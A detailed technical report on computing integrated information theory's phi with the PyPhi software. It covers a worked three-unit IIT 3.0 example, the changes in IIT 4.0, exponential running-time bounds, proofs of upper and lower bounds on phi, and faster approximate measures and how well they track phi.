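# PyPhi and the computational cost of integrated information theory's phi

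## How PyPhi computes phi for a three-unit network

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004 and has since revised several times with his group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. It starts from experience rather than from the brain. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023), which presents the current version, takes it as beyond doubt that experience exists and ascribes five further properties to every possible experience. Intrinsicality means that an experience exists for the one who has it. Information means that it is this experience and not some other. Integration means that it is a single whole, so nobody sees the left half of a room separately from the right half. Exclusion means that it has a border, which includes the room in view but not the wall behind one's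 head. Composition means that it has structure, such as a body lying on a bed in a room.

IIT then pairs each property with a causal condition that a physical system must meet to be conscious. The system must have causal power over itself, its present state must specify a particular cause and a particular effect, and it must lose some of that power however it is cut into parts. The power must also belong to a definite set of units, and subsets of those units must have causes and effects of their own. Phi (Φ) measures how much power the system loses under a cut, and according to IIT it is the quantity of consciousness. It can't be determined from a system's behaviour, so it has to be calculated. Albantakis and colleagues call the step from the properties of experience to the causal conditions an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction. A reader who rejects that step can accept the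 arithmetic below without accepting that it measures consciousness.

### The program and its versions

Tononi's group calculates phi with a Python program called PyPhi. It was inspired by MATLAB code by Larissa Albantakis, Masafumi Oizumi and five others, according to its page on the Python Package Index. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the public repository to April 2014, a month before the paper that set out IIT 3.0. Mayner, Marshall and colleagues described the program in a 2017 preprint, *PyPhi*, which the journal *PLOS Computational Biology* published in July 2018. The code is free to use and change under the GNU General Public License, version 3. Its developers offer it as a reference implementation, against which other people can check their own versions. Mayner writes in his Wisconsin dissertation, *Integrated Information Theory* (2023), that the group also used PyPhi to develop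 and test the ideas that became IIT 4.0.

The standard installation command installs PyPhi 1.2.0, which computes IIT 3.0, the 2014 version of the theory. The PyPhi package page still listed 1.2.0 as the current release in mid-November 2026, and the changelog copied in Safety's *Pyphi* dates it to June 2019. Computing IIT 4.0, the 2023 version, requires PyPhi 2.0, which was in development in the public repository in July 2026. PyPhi's documentation describes this development version as a work in progress that may have bugs. The worked example below follows IIT 3.0 because the published walkthroughs give nearly every intermediate number for it.

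### The input

PyPhi starts from a transition probability matrix (TPM), a table that gives the probability of each unit's next state for every possible state of the system. To fill it in, one sets the system to each state in turn and observes the next state, repeating the trial many times if the units are noisy.

The example comes from Oizumi, Albantakis and Tononi (2014), in *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, the paper that introduced IIT 3.0. It has three units, each a logic gate that is either on (1) or off (0). A is an OR gate, which comes on if B or C was on. B is an AND gate and needs both A and C. C is an XOR gate, which comes on if exactly one of A and B was on. With states written in the order ABC, the whole system fits in eight rows:

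| State now | Next state |
|---|---|
| 000 | 000 |
| 100 | 001 |
| 010 | 101 |
| 110 | 100 |
| 001 | 100 |
| 101 | 111 |
| 011 | 101 |
| 111 | 110 |

The calculation concerns one state at a time, here 100: A on, B and C off.

Two assumptions stand behind the table. The next state may depend only on the present one, with no memory of anything earlier. And units may not influence one another within a time step, so that once the present state is known, their next states are independent:

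$$\Pr(S_{t+1} \mid S_t) = \prod_{N \in S} \Pr(N_{t+1} \mid S_t)$$

The second assumption lets PyPhi store one column per unit instead of one per state, so the table for three units has 24 numbers instead of 64. If a user supplies the larger table and it violates the assumption, PyPhi stops with an error. Mayner and colleagues warn that tables estimated from recordings such as EEG may not satisfy either assumption.

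PyPhi gives every previous state the same weight, regardless of how often the system visits it. This network never enters 010 or 011 on its own, since no row of the table leads to either state, yet both count fully as possible pasts. PyPhi weights states equally because IIT is meant to measure how the units can affect one another, and weighting them by their frequency in an undisturbed run would mix those effects with the system's usual behavior.

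### What one mechanism does

A mechanism is any subset of the units in its current state. Its purview is the set of units whose past or next state it constrains. For each pair of mechanism and purview, PyPhi computes one probability distribution over the purview's next state and one over its past state.

To find the effect of A alone, which is on, over a purview of all three units, PyPhi holds A on and replaces the inputs from B and C with random noise. Each connection gets separate noise so that a shared input isn't mistaken for an influence of A. A then comes on next with probability 3/4 (an OR gate with two random inputs), B with probability 1/2 (A is on, so only C matters) and C with probability 1/2. Multiplying these gives 3/16 for each of the four next states in which A is on, and 1/16 for each of the other four. If A were random too, B's probability would be 1/4 and the other two would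 be the same, so the only effect of A being on is to raise B's probability to 1/2.

On the cause side, PyPhi applies Bayes' rule. If an OR gate is on, at least one of its inputs was on, which rules out 000 and 100 as the previous state and leaves the other six with probability 1/6 each.

So far this measures only how much a mechanism constrains its purview. To find how much of that constraint belongs to the mechanism as a whole, PyPhi cuts the connections between parts of the mechanism and parts of the purview, replaces them with noise, and measures how much the distribution changes. IIT 3.0 measures the change with the earth mover's distance, which is the amount of probability that has to be moved from one state to another, multiplied by the number of units that differ between the two states. PyPhi tries every allowed cut and keeps the one that changes the distribution least, called the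 minimum information partition. The distance under that cut is the mechanism's irreducibility, small phi (φ).

The mechanism ABC with ABC as its purview shows the arithmetic at its simplest. The full state 100 leads to 001 with certainty. The least damaging cut on the effect side severs everything that leads into B and leaves the inputs to A and C alone. A and C therefore still go to 0 and 1. B, now an AND gate fed with noise, comes on a quarter of the time. The state 001 falls from probability 1 to 3/4, and 011 picks up the missing 1/4. These two states differ in one unit, so

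φ (effect) = 1/4 × 1 = 1/4.

The same pairing has a higher value on the cause side. Only 110 and 001 lead to 100, so each has probability 1/2. Cutting A out of the mechanism makes 000 a possible past too, and each of the three states then has probability 1/3. Restoring the original distribution requires moving the 1/3 on 000, half of it to 110, two units away, and half to 001, one unit away. Multiplying each amount by the distance it moves and adding the results gives 1/6 × 2 + 1/6 × 1 = 1/2. PyPhi's *IIT 3.0 Paper (2014)*, the official walkthrough of this network, gives the same two values. It also notes that a different cut ties for the minimum on the cause side, and that it is undefined which of the tied cuts the program reports.

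Only the smaller of the cause and effect values counts. Oizumi and colleagues defend this rule with the example of a unit that receives input from the system but sends nothing back. An outside observer could learn about the system's past from that unit, but the unit's state makes no difference to the system, and IIT counts only differences that the system makes to itself.

### The search over purviews

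The purview of the mechanism ABC can be smaller than ABC, so PyPhi repeats the cutting for every possible purview and keeps the one with the highest φ, separately for causes and for effects. This follows the exclusion condition for mechanisms, under which each mechanism has one cause and one effect, both the most irreducible available.

The standard illustration is the cause of BC, with both units off. Consider the past states of A and B. C is an XOR gate, so if it is off, A and B must have been equal, which leaves 00 and 11. B is also off, which makes 00 more likely. If A was off, B was certain to go off, but if A was on, B went off only half the time, depending on the unknown state of C. The weights are therefore 1 and 1/2, which give probabilities of 2/3 for 00 and 1/3 for 11. Cutting B out makes both probabilities 1/2. The difference between the two distributions is 1/6 of the probability,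 moved between states that differ in two units, so φ = 2 × 1/6 = 1/3. No other purview gives BC a higher value on the cause side, so AB is its cause.

The search also changes the result for ABC. Its effect over all three units scored only 1/4 because a cut at B made so little difference. When the purview contains only A and C, every allowed cut makes a difference of at least 1/2, so ABC ends with φ = 1/2 on both the cause and effect sides.

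A mechanism with a positive φ for both its cause and its effect forms a distinction (a concept, in the vocabulary of IIT 3.0). Three units give seven mechanisms, and all but AC form distinctions. A and B have a φ of 1/6 each, C and AB 1/4 each, BC 1/3 and ABC 1/2. AC fails because C is off, which is enough to keep the AND gate B off at the next step regardless of A, and A and C have no other effect that needs both of them. Separating them therefore changes no probability, so φ is zero. This result depends on the state as much as on the wiring, because if A and C were both on, turning B on would require both.

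### From the mechanisms to the system

The six distinctions make up the system's cause-effect structure, which in IIT represents what the experience is like. To compute Φ in version 3.0, PyPhi divides the system's units into two groups, cuts the connections between them in one direction, and rebuilds the whole structure from the altered table. Three units allow six such one-way cuts.

The least damaging cut severs the connections from A and B to C, so C turns on and off at random. This eliminates four distinctions (C, AB, BC and ABC) and leaves A and B unchanged. C, as a mechanism, no longer has a cause. AB loses its only joint effect, which was on C. The causes of BC and ABC depended partly on the information C's state carried about the past, and it no longer carries any.

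PyPhi again measures this loss with the earth mover's distance, but this time it moves small phi (φ). The φ of a distinction lost to the cut moves to a null point, where the distributions are unconstrained, and adds to the loss φ times the distance between the distinction's distributions and the unconstrained ones. By this measure, the intact structure is 2.11 from the null point. A has a φ of 1/6 and a distance of 1/3 on the cause side plus 1/4 on the effect side, so it contributes 7/72, or just under 0.1. B contributes the same amount. Both survive the cut, so the loss is 2.11 − 0.19 = 1.92. None of the other five cuts causes a smaller loss, so Φ for the system in this state is 1.92.

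To check whether ABC is the right set of units, PyPhi runs the same analysis on every subset, holding the units outside it in their current state. Each single unit scores zero because it has no connection to itself. AB also scores zero because, with C held off, the AND gate stays off whatever A does, so a cut from A to B changes nothing. With B held off, A and C copy each other, and the same arithmetic gives this loop a Φ of 1. With A held on, B and C also form a loop (B copies C, and C takes the opposite of B), which scores 1. ABC has a higher Φ than any of these subsets, so it is the complex. According to IIT, the complex is the set of units that has the experience, and the smaller loops inside it have none of their own.

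A larger network can contain several complexes as long as they share no units. The walkthrough includes a seven-unit network that contains ABC, with Φ still at 1.92, and a pair, FG, with Φ of 0.069. Oizumi and colleagues had reported a third complex, DE. It no longer counts as one because PyPhi now fixes outside units only in their current state, whereas the original analysis also fixed their past state. Under the theory, this change in the treatment of outside units removed a subject of experience from the network, which is a good reason to ask which version and settings produced any published value of Φ. Those settings include the distance measure, since PyPhi offers several besides the earth mover's distance.

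### What IIT 4.0 changed

*IIT Wiki* (Hendren et al., 2024), the Wisconsin centre's online guide to the theory, lists six steps in the current procedure: define a model of the substrate, select a candidate set of units, compute its intrinsic information, compute its integrated information, identify the main complex, and unfold that complex's structure. In this IIT 4.0 procedure, PyPhi finds the complex before building its structure. In the IIT 3.0 procedure above, it has to build a cause-effect structure for each candidate set, and another for each cut, before it can identify the complex.

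What makes this possible is a separate quantity for the system as a whole, system phi (φ_s). The system in its present state picks out one cause state and one effect state, those over which it has the most causal power. PyPhi then cuts the system and measures how far the cut weakens its hold on those two states. On the effect side the formula is

$$\varphi_e = p \,\log_2\!\left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{cut}}}\right)$$

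where $p$ is the probability of the chosen effect state in the intact system and $p_{\text{cut}}$ its probability after the cut. If the cut makes the state more likely, φ counts as zero. The cause side has a similar formula, and φ_s is again the smaller of the two. To choose the cut, PyPhi first divides each candidate's cost by the largest cost that a cut of that shape could have in any system, so that cuts through many connections compete fairly with cuts through few. In a small example that Albantakis and colleagues give, a pair of units with φ_s = 0.17 beats both one of its own members (0.04) and the full set of three (0.13), and so the pair is the complex.

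The same formula replaces the earth mover's distance for single mechanisms. In the earlier example, a cut lowered the probability of 001 from 1 to 3/4. The old measure gives a value of 1/4 for this change, and the new one gives log₂(4/3), about 0.42. (IIT 4.0 no longer allows this cut, because it leaves the mechanism in one piece and severs only part of its purview.) Oizumi and colleagues had presented the earth mover's distance as the measure of choice for the time being. Albantakis and colleagues claim that the new measure, the intrinsic difference, is the only one with three properties they derive from the theory. It is zero only when the system makes no difference. It grows when one adds noiseless units and shrinks when one adds pure noise. It also concerns one specific state, whereas the old measure compared whole distributions. The strength of this argument for the new measure depends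 on whether one accepts the three properties.

IIT 4.0 also adds relations. Two or more distinctions form a relation when their causes or effects include the same unit in the same state. To compute a relation's φ, PyPhi divides each distinction's φ evenly among the units in its cause and effect, multiplies the share per unit by the number of units in the overlap, and takes the lowest result among the distinctions involved. A distinction now counts only if its cause and effect agree with the states selected for the system as a whole.

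Finally, Φ is now defined as the sum of φ over all the distinctions and relations of the complex, rather than as the loss under a cut. Version 3.0 used Φ both to choose the complex and to measure how conscious it is. Now φ_s is used for the choice and Φ for the measurement, and the two numbers can differ widely. Albantakis and colleagues analyse six units connected in a one-way ring and get a φ_s of 1.74, but the ring has only one distinction for each unit and few relations. Six units wired as a lattice also form a single complex, with 27 distinctions, more than 1.5 million relations and a Φ of 11,452. The number of possible relations grows so fast with the number of distinctions that relations dominate the sum. A Φ of 1.92 from the packaged PyPhi and a Φ of 11,452 from the development version therefore measure different quantities and should not be compared on one scale.

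## Why the calculation takes exponential time

The three-unit example needed six system cuts, seven mechanisms and up to seven purviews for each mechanism, which is trivial work for a computer. Larger networks are hard because PyPhi nests these searches. It tries every candidate set of units, every cut of each set, every mechanism under each cut, every purview for each mechanism, and every partition of each mechanism-purview pair.

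### Counting the nested searches

The counts below are for IIT 3.0 with two-state units.

| What PyPhi goes through | Number for n units | n = 3 | n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate systems | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 | 1,023 |
| One-way cuts of the full system | 2ⁿ − 2 | 6 | 1,022 |
| Mechanisms in the full system | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 | 1,023 |
| Purviews per mechanism, for causes and again for effects | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 | 1,023 |
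| Two-part partitions of the largest mechanism and purview | 2²ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 | 31 | 524,287 |
| States in the largest distribution | 2ⁿ | 8 | 1,024 |

The counts in the table multiply, so the total is much larger than any single row. Building one cause-effect structure for three units takes up to 578 comparisons between an intact distribution and a partitioned one. For ten units, it takes about 3.5 billion. PyPhi then rebuilds the structure for each of the 1,022 cuts, which brings the total to about 3.6 trillion. It must also analyse the smaller candidate systems, and the whole calculation covers only one state of the network.

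In his dissertation, Mayner puts the running time at no more than the order of n × 103ⁿ. This replaces the bound of n × 53ⁿ that he and his colleagues gave earlier, which was too low; he attributes this to an error in counting mechanisms. At ten units, the new bound is about 770 times larger. Mayner also rejects a separate calculation by Hanson and Walker (2023) as incorrect.

One can recover the number 103 from the table. A general algorithm for the earth mover's distance takes time proportional to z × 2³ᶻ for a purview of z units, because it is cubic in the number of states. For a candidate system of k units, the cuts contribute a factor of 2ᵏ. Partitioning the mechanisms contributes 3ᵏ, since each unit is either outside the mechanism or in one of its two parts. The purviews contribute 17ᵏ: a unit is either outside the purview, or in one of two parts at a cost of 8 each, and 1 + 2 × 8 =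 17. The product is 102ᵏ, and adding this up over all candidate systems gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n}\binom{n}{k}\,102^k = 103^n,$$

with the remaining factor of n coming from the distance algorithm.

### Measured running times

Mayner and colleagues timed PyPhi on rings of noisy majority gates, in which neighbouring units influence each other. On 32 processor cores, finding the main complex took about 1 second for three units, 16 seconds for five and 2.75 hours for seven. Going from five units to seven multiplied the time by about 619. If each further pair of units did the same, nine units would take roughly 71 days and eleven units 120 years.

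This extrapolation is this report's own and rests on two measurements of one kind of network. The factor may well not be constant, since it was only 16 between three and five units. The worst-case bound grows by a factor of nearly 15,000 between five and seven units, so PyPhi evidently avoids most of the work that the bound includes.

Running time varies a great deal with a network's wiring, which determines how much of the search PyPhi can skip. The stated practical limit of about 10 to 12 units is therefore best read as what is feasible for favourable networks. The majority-gate ring is not one of them, since eleven units would take 120 years.

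### Savings that keep the answer exact

The largest saving comes from a theorem: Φ is zero unless the network is strongly connected, meaning that every unit can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries. The proof is short. Suppose unit a has no path to unit b. Let X contain a and everything a can reach, and let Y contain the rest, including b. No connection runs from X to Y, because its target would then be reachable from a and would belong to X. Cutting the connections from X to Y is one of the one-way cuts that PyPhi has to consider, and here it removes nothing. The transition table stays the same, so the cause-effect structure does too, and the loss is zero. Φ is the smallest loss over all cuts, and no loss is negative, so Φ is zero. (The proof that Mayner and colleagues print chooses Y by direct connections, which can leave a connection across the cut in a one-way chain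 of three units. Choosing by reachability closes the gap.)

PyPhi therefore discards every candidate system that isn't strongly connected before starting the slow calculations. Seven units form 120 candidate systems with at least two members. If every unit connects to every other, all 120 remain. In a two-way ring, only the unbroken stretches and the full ring remain, 36 in total. In a one-way ring, removing any unit breaks the loop, so only the full ring remains.

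A similar argument applies to single mechanisms. If a mechanism and its purview can each be split into two groups so that each group in the mechanism is connected only to its counterpart in the purview, then partitioning them that way changes nothing, and φ is zero. In the three-unit example, no unit connects to itself, so when AB is both the mechanism and the effect purview, A affects only B and B affects only A within that purview. PyPhi can therefore skip the purview without computing any probabilities.

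These two savings depend on information about which connections exist, which the user can supply as a separate matrix. Without that matrix, PyPhi treats everything as connected to everything, which gives the right answer but takes longer. An error in the matrix can make the answer wrong.

PyPhi also computes the earth mover's distance faster for effect distributions. The units in an effect purview are independent once the present state is known, so the distance between two distributions is the sum of the distances for the individual units. In the earlier example of ABC's effect, the cut changed only B's probability, by 1/4, so PyPhi gets the distance without comparing all eight states. The time this takes is proportional to z instead of z × 2³ᶻ. Cause distributions generally lack this independence, so the shortcut applies to only half of the comparisons and does not lower the exponential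 bound.

Finally, PyPhi stores results it will need again, such as the cause distribution of A alone, which the calculations for mechanisms AB and AC both use. It also saves finished system analyses to disk, and users have to clear these after an upgrade that changes the algorithm.

### What IIT 4.0 adds

Finding the complex from φ_s removes one layer of nesting, but two other changes push the cost back up.

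One reason is the number of partitions. Albantakis and colleagues allow a system to be divided into any number of parts, and the partition severs each part's inputs, outputs or both. This gives three units 54 partitions instead of six cuts, and ten units about 48.7 million instead of 1,022. Many of these sever the same connections, so a program can drop duplicates. But the number of ways to divide n units into parts eventually exceeds any fixed number raised to the power n, so an exhaustive search takes more than exponential time.

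The other change is the addition of relations. A system of n units has up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions, and any group of distinctions may form a relation, so there can be up to

$$2^{\,2^n-1}-1$$

of them. For six units that is about 9 × 10¹⁸. Listing them one by one would be hopeless well before ten units.

Fortunately Φ needs only their sum, and the sum has a shortcut. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, write it as a formula over units. Take one unit in one state and collect the K distinctions whose cause or effect includes it. Divide the φ of each distinction by the number of units in its cause and effect, and sort the results from smallest to largest as r₁, r₂ and so on. The weakest member of a relation sets the relation's φ. The distinction in place i is the weakest member of every group that combines it with at least one distinction further up the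 list, and there are 2ᴷ⁻ⁱ − 1 such groups. This unit therefore contributes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} r_i\,\bigl(2^{K-i}-1\bigr).$$

The exact total is the sum of the contributions from all units and states, plus a term for distinctions whose own cause and effect overlap. The running time no longer grows doubly exponentially, although the size of the answer does. PyPhi still has to find up to 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions.

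### Whether phi itself is hard to compute

Everything so far concerns one algorithm, and a different one might be much faster. Only a proof about the problem itself could rule that out. Such a proof usually shows that the problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. No one knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

The exponential number of ways to divide a system in two is not enough to show that computing Φ is NP-hard. A graph also has exponentially many cuts, yet standard algorithms find its smallest cut in polynomial time without trying them all. Some papers state that Φ is NP-hard, and *Beyond Feedforward Networks* (Berdinsky and Ushakov, 2026) bases this claim on the need to go through every division of the system.

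*Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory* (2017) notes that the earliest version of Φ is submodular, a property akin to diminishing returns: adding a unit to a small set increases the measure by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. For submodular measures, an existing algorithm finds the minimum partition in polynomial time. Later versions of Φ are not submodular, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them. That doesn't prove the search is hard for them, and any claim of hardness has to specify the version.

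A claim of NP-hardness also depends on the form of the input. PyPhi's input for n units is a table of n × 2ⁿ numbers, which is already exponential in n. Since 103 is about 2⁶·⁷, a running time of n × 103ⁿ is polynomial in the length of that table. If computing the Φ of IIT 3.0 were NP-hard for inputs in this form, PyPhi's algorithm would show that P equals NP. A plausible hardness claim must therefore concern a compact description of the network, such as a wiring diagram with a short rule for each unit. A brief literature search found no such proof for IIT 3.0 or 4.0. Without one, "exponential in the number of units, by every known exact method" is a safer description than "NP-hard".

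### Upper bounds

Zaeemzadeh and Tononi prove upper bounds on the quantities of IIT 4.0, which also apply to networks that are too large to compute. In the central step of the proof, a unit has probability p of entering some state, and a partition replaces k of its inputs with noise. The new probability is an average over 2ᵏ combinations of inputs, one of which is the actual one, so it is at least p/2ᵏ. The logarithm in the formula for φ can therefore grow by at most 1 for each severed connection.

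It follows that a mechanism's φ over a purview cannot exceed the number of possible connections between them, and that φ_s for n units cannot exceed n(n − 1). The sum of φ over all distinctions cannot exceed (n²/2) × 2ⁿ. The upper bound on the sum over relations grows as n² × 2^(2ⁿ), which has more than 300,000 digits for 20 units.

No system with more than one unit can reach all these upper bounds at once. If one mechanism reaches its maximum, none of its subsets or supersets can reach theirs over a purview that shares units with it. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi also constructed networks of up to eight units in which all mechanisms of a given size fully determine their own units' next state. The summed φ of their distinctions came close to a tighter, numerically computed bound that grows roughly as 2ⁿ. It is unknown whether this tighter bound holds for every system.

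The results apply to any set of units, whether or not it is a complex. A network could therefore have an enormous sum of φ and still not count as a subject of experience under IIT, if some part of it has a higher φ_s. The upper bound also doesn't show that any complex comes close to it.

### A ring with a provably large phi

Mayeux (2026), in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates*, supplies a result from the other direction. The network is a ring of N identical units. Each unit takes input from itself and its next two clockwise neighbours, and turns on if an odd number of the three were on. For every N of at least 8 that is not divisible by 3, Mayeux proves that the whole ring has a higher φ_s than any of its parts, in every state. When all units are on, moreover,

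$$\Phi \;\ge\; 2^{\lfloor N^2/8\rfloor}\cdot\frac{2^{-N}}{2N}\;-\;1.$$

At 20 units this exceeds 2.6 × 10⁷, and at 40 units it exceeds 10⁴⁶.

The proof that the ring is a complex calculates φ_s by counting the units that lose an input under a partition. With an exclusive-or rule, a unit that loses any one input is equally likely to be in either state next, and losing more inputs doesn't change this. Each such unit therefore adds exactly 1 to the partition's φ_s. The same count holds for causes because every state of the ring has exactly one predecessor when N is not divisible by 3.

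IIT 4.0 uses the partition with the lowest cost relative to the number of possible connections it severs. Dividing the ring into three nearly equal arcs affects at most four units and severs many possible connections. Mayeux shows that the ratio for this division is lower than for any partition affecting three units or fewer. The partition IIT 4.0 uses must therefore affect at least four units, so the ring's φ_s is at least 4.

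Removing one or more units leaves a gap in the set. A partition can then cut off the half of the remaining set that lies just before the gap. Only the unit next to the gap can still receive input from across the gap, so this partition affects at most one unit. For a set of k units, this limits φ_s to 4k/(k + 1), which is always below 4.

The bound on Φ comes from the number of relations. Every run of three or more consecutive units forms a distinction, and at least N²/8 of these runs include any given unit. Any two or more of those distinctions overlap at that unit and so form a relation. This gives about 2^(N²/8) relations, so Φ is very large even if each contributes only the tiny amount assumed in the proof.

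Mayeux first expected Φ to grow doubly exponentially, like the upper bound, but the ring has too few distinctions for that. Mayeux wrote the definitions of IIT 4.0 and both theorems in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote much of the formal proof, working from statements that Mayeux had set. Lean guarantees that the theorems follow from the definitions as written, but people still have to check whether those definitions match the published theory.

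The result is narrow. The bound on Φ covers only the state with every unit on. The formula is negative up to 11 units and first becomes useful at 13, where it gives 8.8, so it starts just beyond PyPhi's usual range. The theorem compares the ring only with its own parts, and if the ring were wired into something larger, a larger set of units might have a higher Φ. The argument also relies on the regularity of the ring and on the exclusive-or rule, so it offers no general method for irregular networks such as brains. Still, the theorem shows what small-scale computation could not, that a very simple complex can have an enormous Φ under IIT 4.0. A ring of 20 identical gates has more than 2,000 times the Φ that Albantakis and colleagues computed for their six-unit lattice, which was 11,452.

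## Faster measures and how well they track phi

Mayeux could prove a bound for the ring because all its units follow the same simple rule. For an irregular network of more than about a dozen units, researchers can either skip part of PyPhi's search and accept some error, or calculate a different quantity and hope it rises and falls with phi.

### PyPhi's own shortcuts

PyPhi includes two shortcuts for IIT 3.0, both off by default. "Cut one" tries only the cuts that isolate a single unit, severing either everything the unit sends or everything it receives. There are 2n such cuts for n units, so a seven-unit system needs 14 instead of 126. Since Φ is the smallest loss over all cuts, a search through fewer cuts can overestimate Φ but never underestimate it. In a three-unit system every one-way cut isolates a single unit, so the shortcut gives the exact value. It is more likely to overestimate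 Φ in a network of two dense groups with few connections between them, because the least damaging cut probably runs between the groups.

On the rings of majority gates described earlier, Mayner and colleagues found that the cut-one approximation reduced computation time from 2.75 hours to 0.63 hours for seven units, and from 16 seconds to 12 seconds for five. PyPhi still has to rebuild the cause-effect structure for each remaining cut.

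PyPhi normally retests every mechanism after each cut, because a cut can turn a reducible mechanism into an irreducible one. The "no new concepts" shortcut retests only the mechanisms that formed distinctions in the uncut system. Mayner and colleagues report that new distinctions are rare in many types of system, so the estimate of phi is often accurate, but it can be too high or too low.

### Measures for recorded data

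Both shortcuts need the full transition probability matrix, which nobody has for a brain. Researchers who work with recordings use quantities that they can estimate from how often one state follows another. Call the state of the whole system X and its state one step later X′, and let Mᵢ and Mᵢ′ be the same two states for part i. Several of these measures compare the actual distribution p of X and X′ with a distribution q that lacks some of the links between parts. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost by using q in place of p:

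$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{x,x'}p(x,x')\log_2\frac{p(x,x')}{q(x,x')}$$

Mutual information uses a q without any links, so that the parts share nothing either at one moment or across time. With H for entropy, the uncertainty about a variable in bits, it is

$$\Phi_{MI}=\sum_i H(M_i,M_i')-H(X,X').$$

Stochastic interaction, which Adam Barrett and Anil Seth proposed as a practical measure in 2011, keeps the correlations between the parts' earlier states. It removes the influence of each part on the others' next states, and also any correlation between those next states:

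$$\Phi_{SI}=\sum_i H(M_i'\mid M_i)-H(X'\mid X).$$

The trouble is that two parts can be correlated at one moment because something outside the system drives both. Masafumi Oizumi and co-workers therefore proposed geometric integrated information, which removes only the influences across time:

$$\Phi_G=\min_q D(p\,\|\,q)\quad\text{with}\quad q(M_i'\mid X)=q(M_i'\mid M_i)\ \text{for every } i.$$

Of the three measures, Φ_G follows IIT's focus on causal influence most closely, but computing it generally requires a numerical search for q. Removing more links loses more information, so Φ_G ≤ Φ_SI ≤ Φ_MI.

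Oizumi's decoder-based measure, Φ*, is the information that successive states share, minus what an observer could still recover with a faulty model:

$$\Phi^*=I(X;X')-I^*.$$

In the faulty model each part depends only on its own past, so q(x′|x) is the product of the parts' separate transition probabilities. The links between parts are missing from the observer's model, while the system that produces the data stays whole. I* is the maximum over β of

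$$-\sum_{x'}p(x')\log_2\sum_x p(x)\,q(x'\mid x)^{\beta}+\sum_{x,x'}p(x,x')\log_2 q(x'\mid x)^{\beta}.$$

IIT sets the system to every possible state and weights each equally, whereas all four of these measures weight states by how often they occur. This difference from phi is more basic than those apparent from their formulas. The table shows its effect for a loop of two units that copy each other. The middle column gives the measures' values when every state is equally likely. If the loop instead starts with one unit on and runs undisturbed, it alternates between 10 and 01 forever, and a recording gives the values in the right column.

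| Measure (bits) | All states equally likely | Undisturbed run from 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Φ_MI | 2 | 1 |
| Φ_SI | 2 | 0 |
| Φ* | 2 | 0 |
| Φ_G | 1 | 0 |

In the undisturbed run, each unit's next state is always the opposite of its current one, so its own past predicts it perfectly and the recording contains no sign that the unit depends on its partner. The Φ of IIT 3.0 is 1 in both cases because the wiring is the same.

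Weighting all states equally is often impossible. A continuous variable such as voltage has no uniform distribution unless it has fixed limits. In *Measuring Integrated Information*, Mediano, Seth and Barrett (2018) accept that a measure based on observed frequencies instead describes a system's dynamics, not its mechanism.

### Finding the best cut without trying them all

These measures also require a search for the least damaging cut. N units have 2^(N−1) − 1 two-way divisions, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. An algorithm by Maurice Queyranne avoids this if the measure is submodular (the diminishing-returns property from the previous section) and has the same value for any set of units as for the set of all remaining units. The algorithm orders the units so that, among all the cuts that separate the last two, the one that isolates the last unit has the lowest value. It records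 that value and merges the two units into one. Merging them is safe because the best cut overall either separates the pair, in which case the algorithm has already recorded its value, or keeps them together. After N − 1 rounds, the lowest recorded value belongs to the least damaging cut. This takes on the order of N³ evaluations of the measure. For 50 units, it takes 41,699 evaluations instead of 5.6 × 10¹⁴.

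Mutual information is submodular, but stochastic interaction and Φ_G are not, so the algorithm might miss their best cuts. In *Efficient Algorithms for Searching the Minimum Information Partition in Integrated Information Theory*, Jun Kitazono, Ryota Kanai and Masafumi Oizumi tested how often this happens. They simulated noisy linear networks of 14 units, small enough to check every division, with 100 networks in each of four settings. For stochastic interaction, the algorithm found the best cut every time. For Φ_G, it found the best cut in all the randomly wired networks and in about 97% of those made of two unconnected halves. When it missed, the cut it chose ranked second or third among the 8,191 possible divisions.

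Kitazono and colleagues consider these misses harmless for estimating the amount of integrated information, though not for locating the cut. The misses look more serious for IIT, because the algorithm assigned some integration to a system that had none. The correct cut ran between the two halves, where Φ_G is zero, but the algorithm separated one unit from the other 13.

For larger networks, the algorithm agreed with a slower random search in every trial, with 50 units for stochastic interaction and 20 for Φ_G. On recordings from the brain surface of an awake monkey, it found the best cut for both measures in all 100 random selections of 14 electrodes. According to the fitted curves, the algorithm would take about 197 seconds to find the best cut for stochastic interaction with 100 units, compared with 10²⁵ seconds for a full search.

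This success doesn't carry over to IIT 4.0. Dividing a measure by a normalising factor can stop it from being submodular, as Kitazono and colleagues point out for mutual information with the factor from IIT 2.0. IIT 4.0 also normalises, as *Intrinsic cause-effect power* (2025) confirms. It allows one-way cuts into many parts, while the tests covered only symmetric divisions into two. Even with a fast search for the system's cut, PyPhi would still have to examine every candidate system and every mechanism.

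### Comparisons with phi in small networks

Nilsen, Juel and Marshall (2019) made the most direct comparison in *Evaluating Approximations and Heuristic Measures of Integrated Information*. They generated 2,032 networks of three to six units, none a relabelled copy of another. The units were deterministic, and each came on if its excitatory inputs outnumbered its inhibitory ones. They used PyPhi to compute the exact Φ of IIT 3.0 for 61,224 states and compared it with 14 alternatives.

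PyPhi's "cut one" and "no new concepts" shortcuts both correlated with Φ at 0.999, and "cut one" overestimated it by about 2% on average. Assuming that the whole network is the complex gave a correlation of 0.94, and removing units that obviously can't belong to the complex raised this to 0.96. But all these methods still take exponential time, and Nilsen and colleagues concluded that they extend the calculation only to slightly larger networks.

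The faster measures don't give a value for each state, so Nilsen and colleagues compared them with each network's highest Φ across all its states.

| Measure | Input | Rank correlation with peak Φ |
|---|---|---|
| State differentiation (number of states the network can enter) | Full transition table | 0.83 |
| Φ* | Time series | 0.82 |
| Signal complexity (how poorly the activity compresses) | Time series | 0.72 |
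| Entropy of the visited states | Time series | 0.71 |
| Stochastic interaction | Time series | 0.54 |
| Mutual information | Time series | 0.31 |

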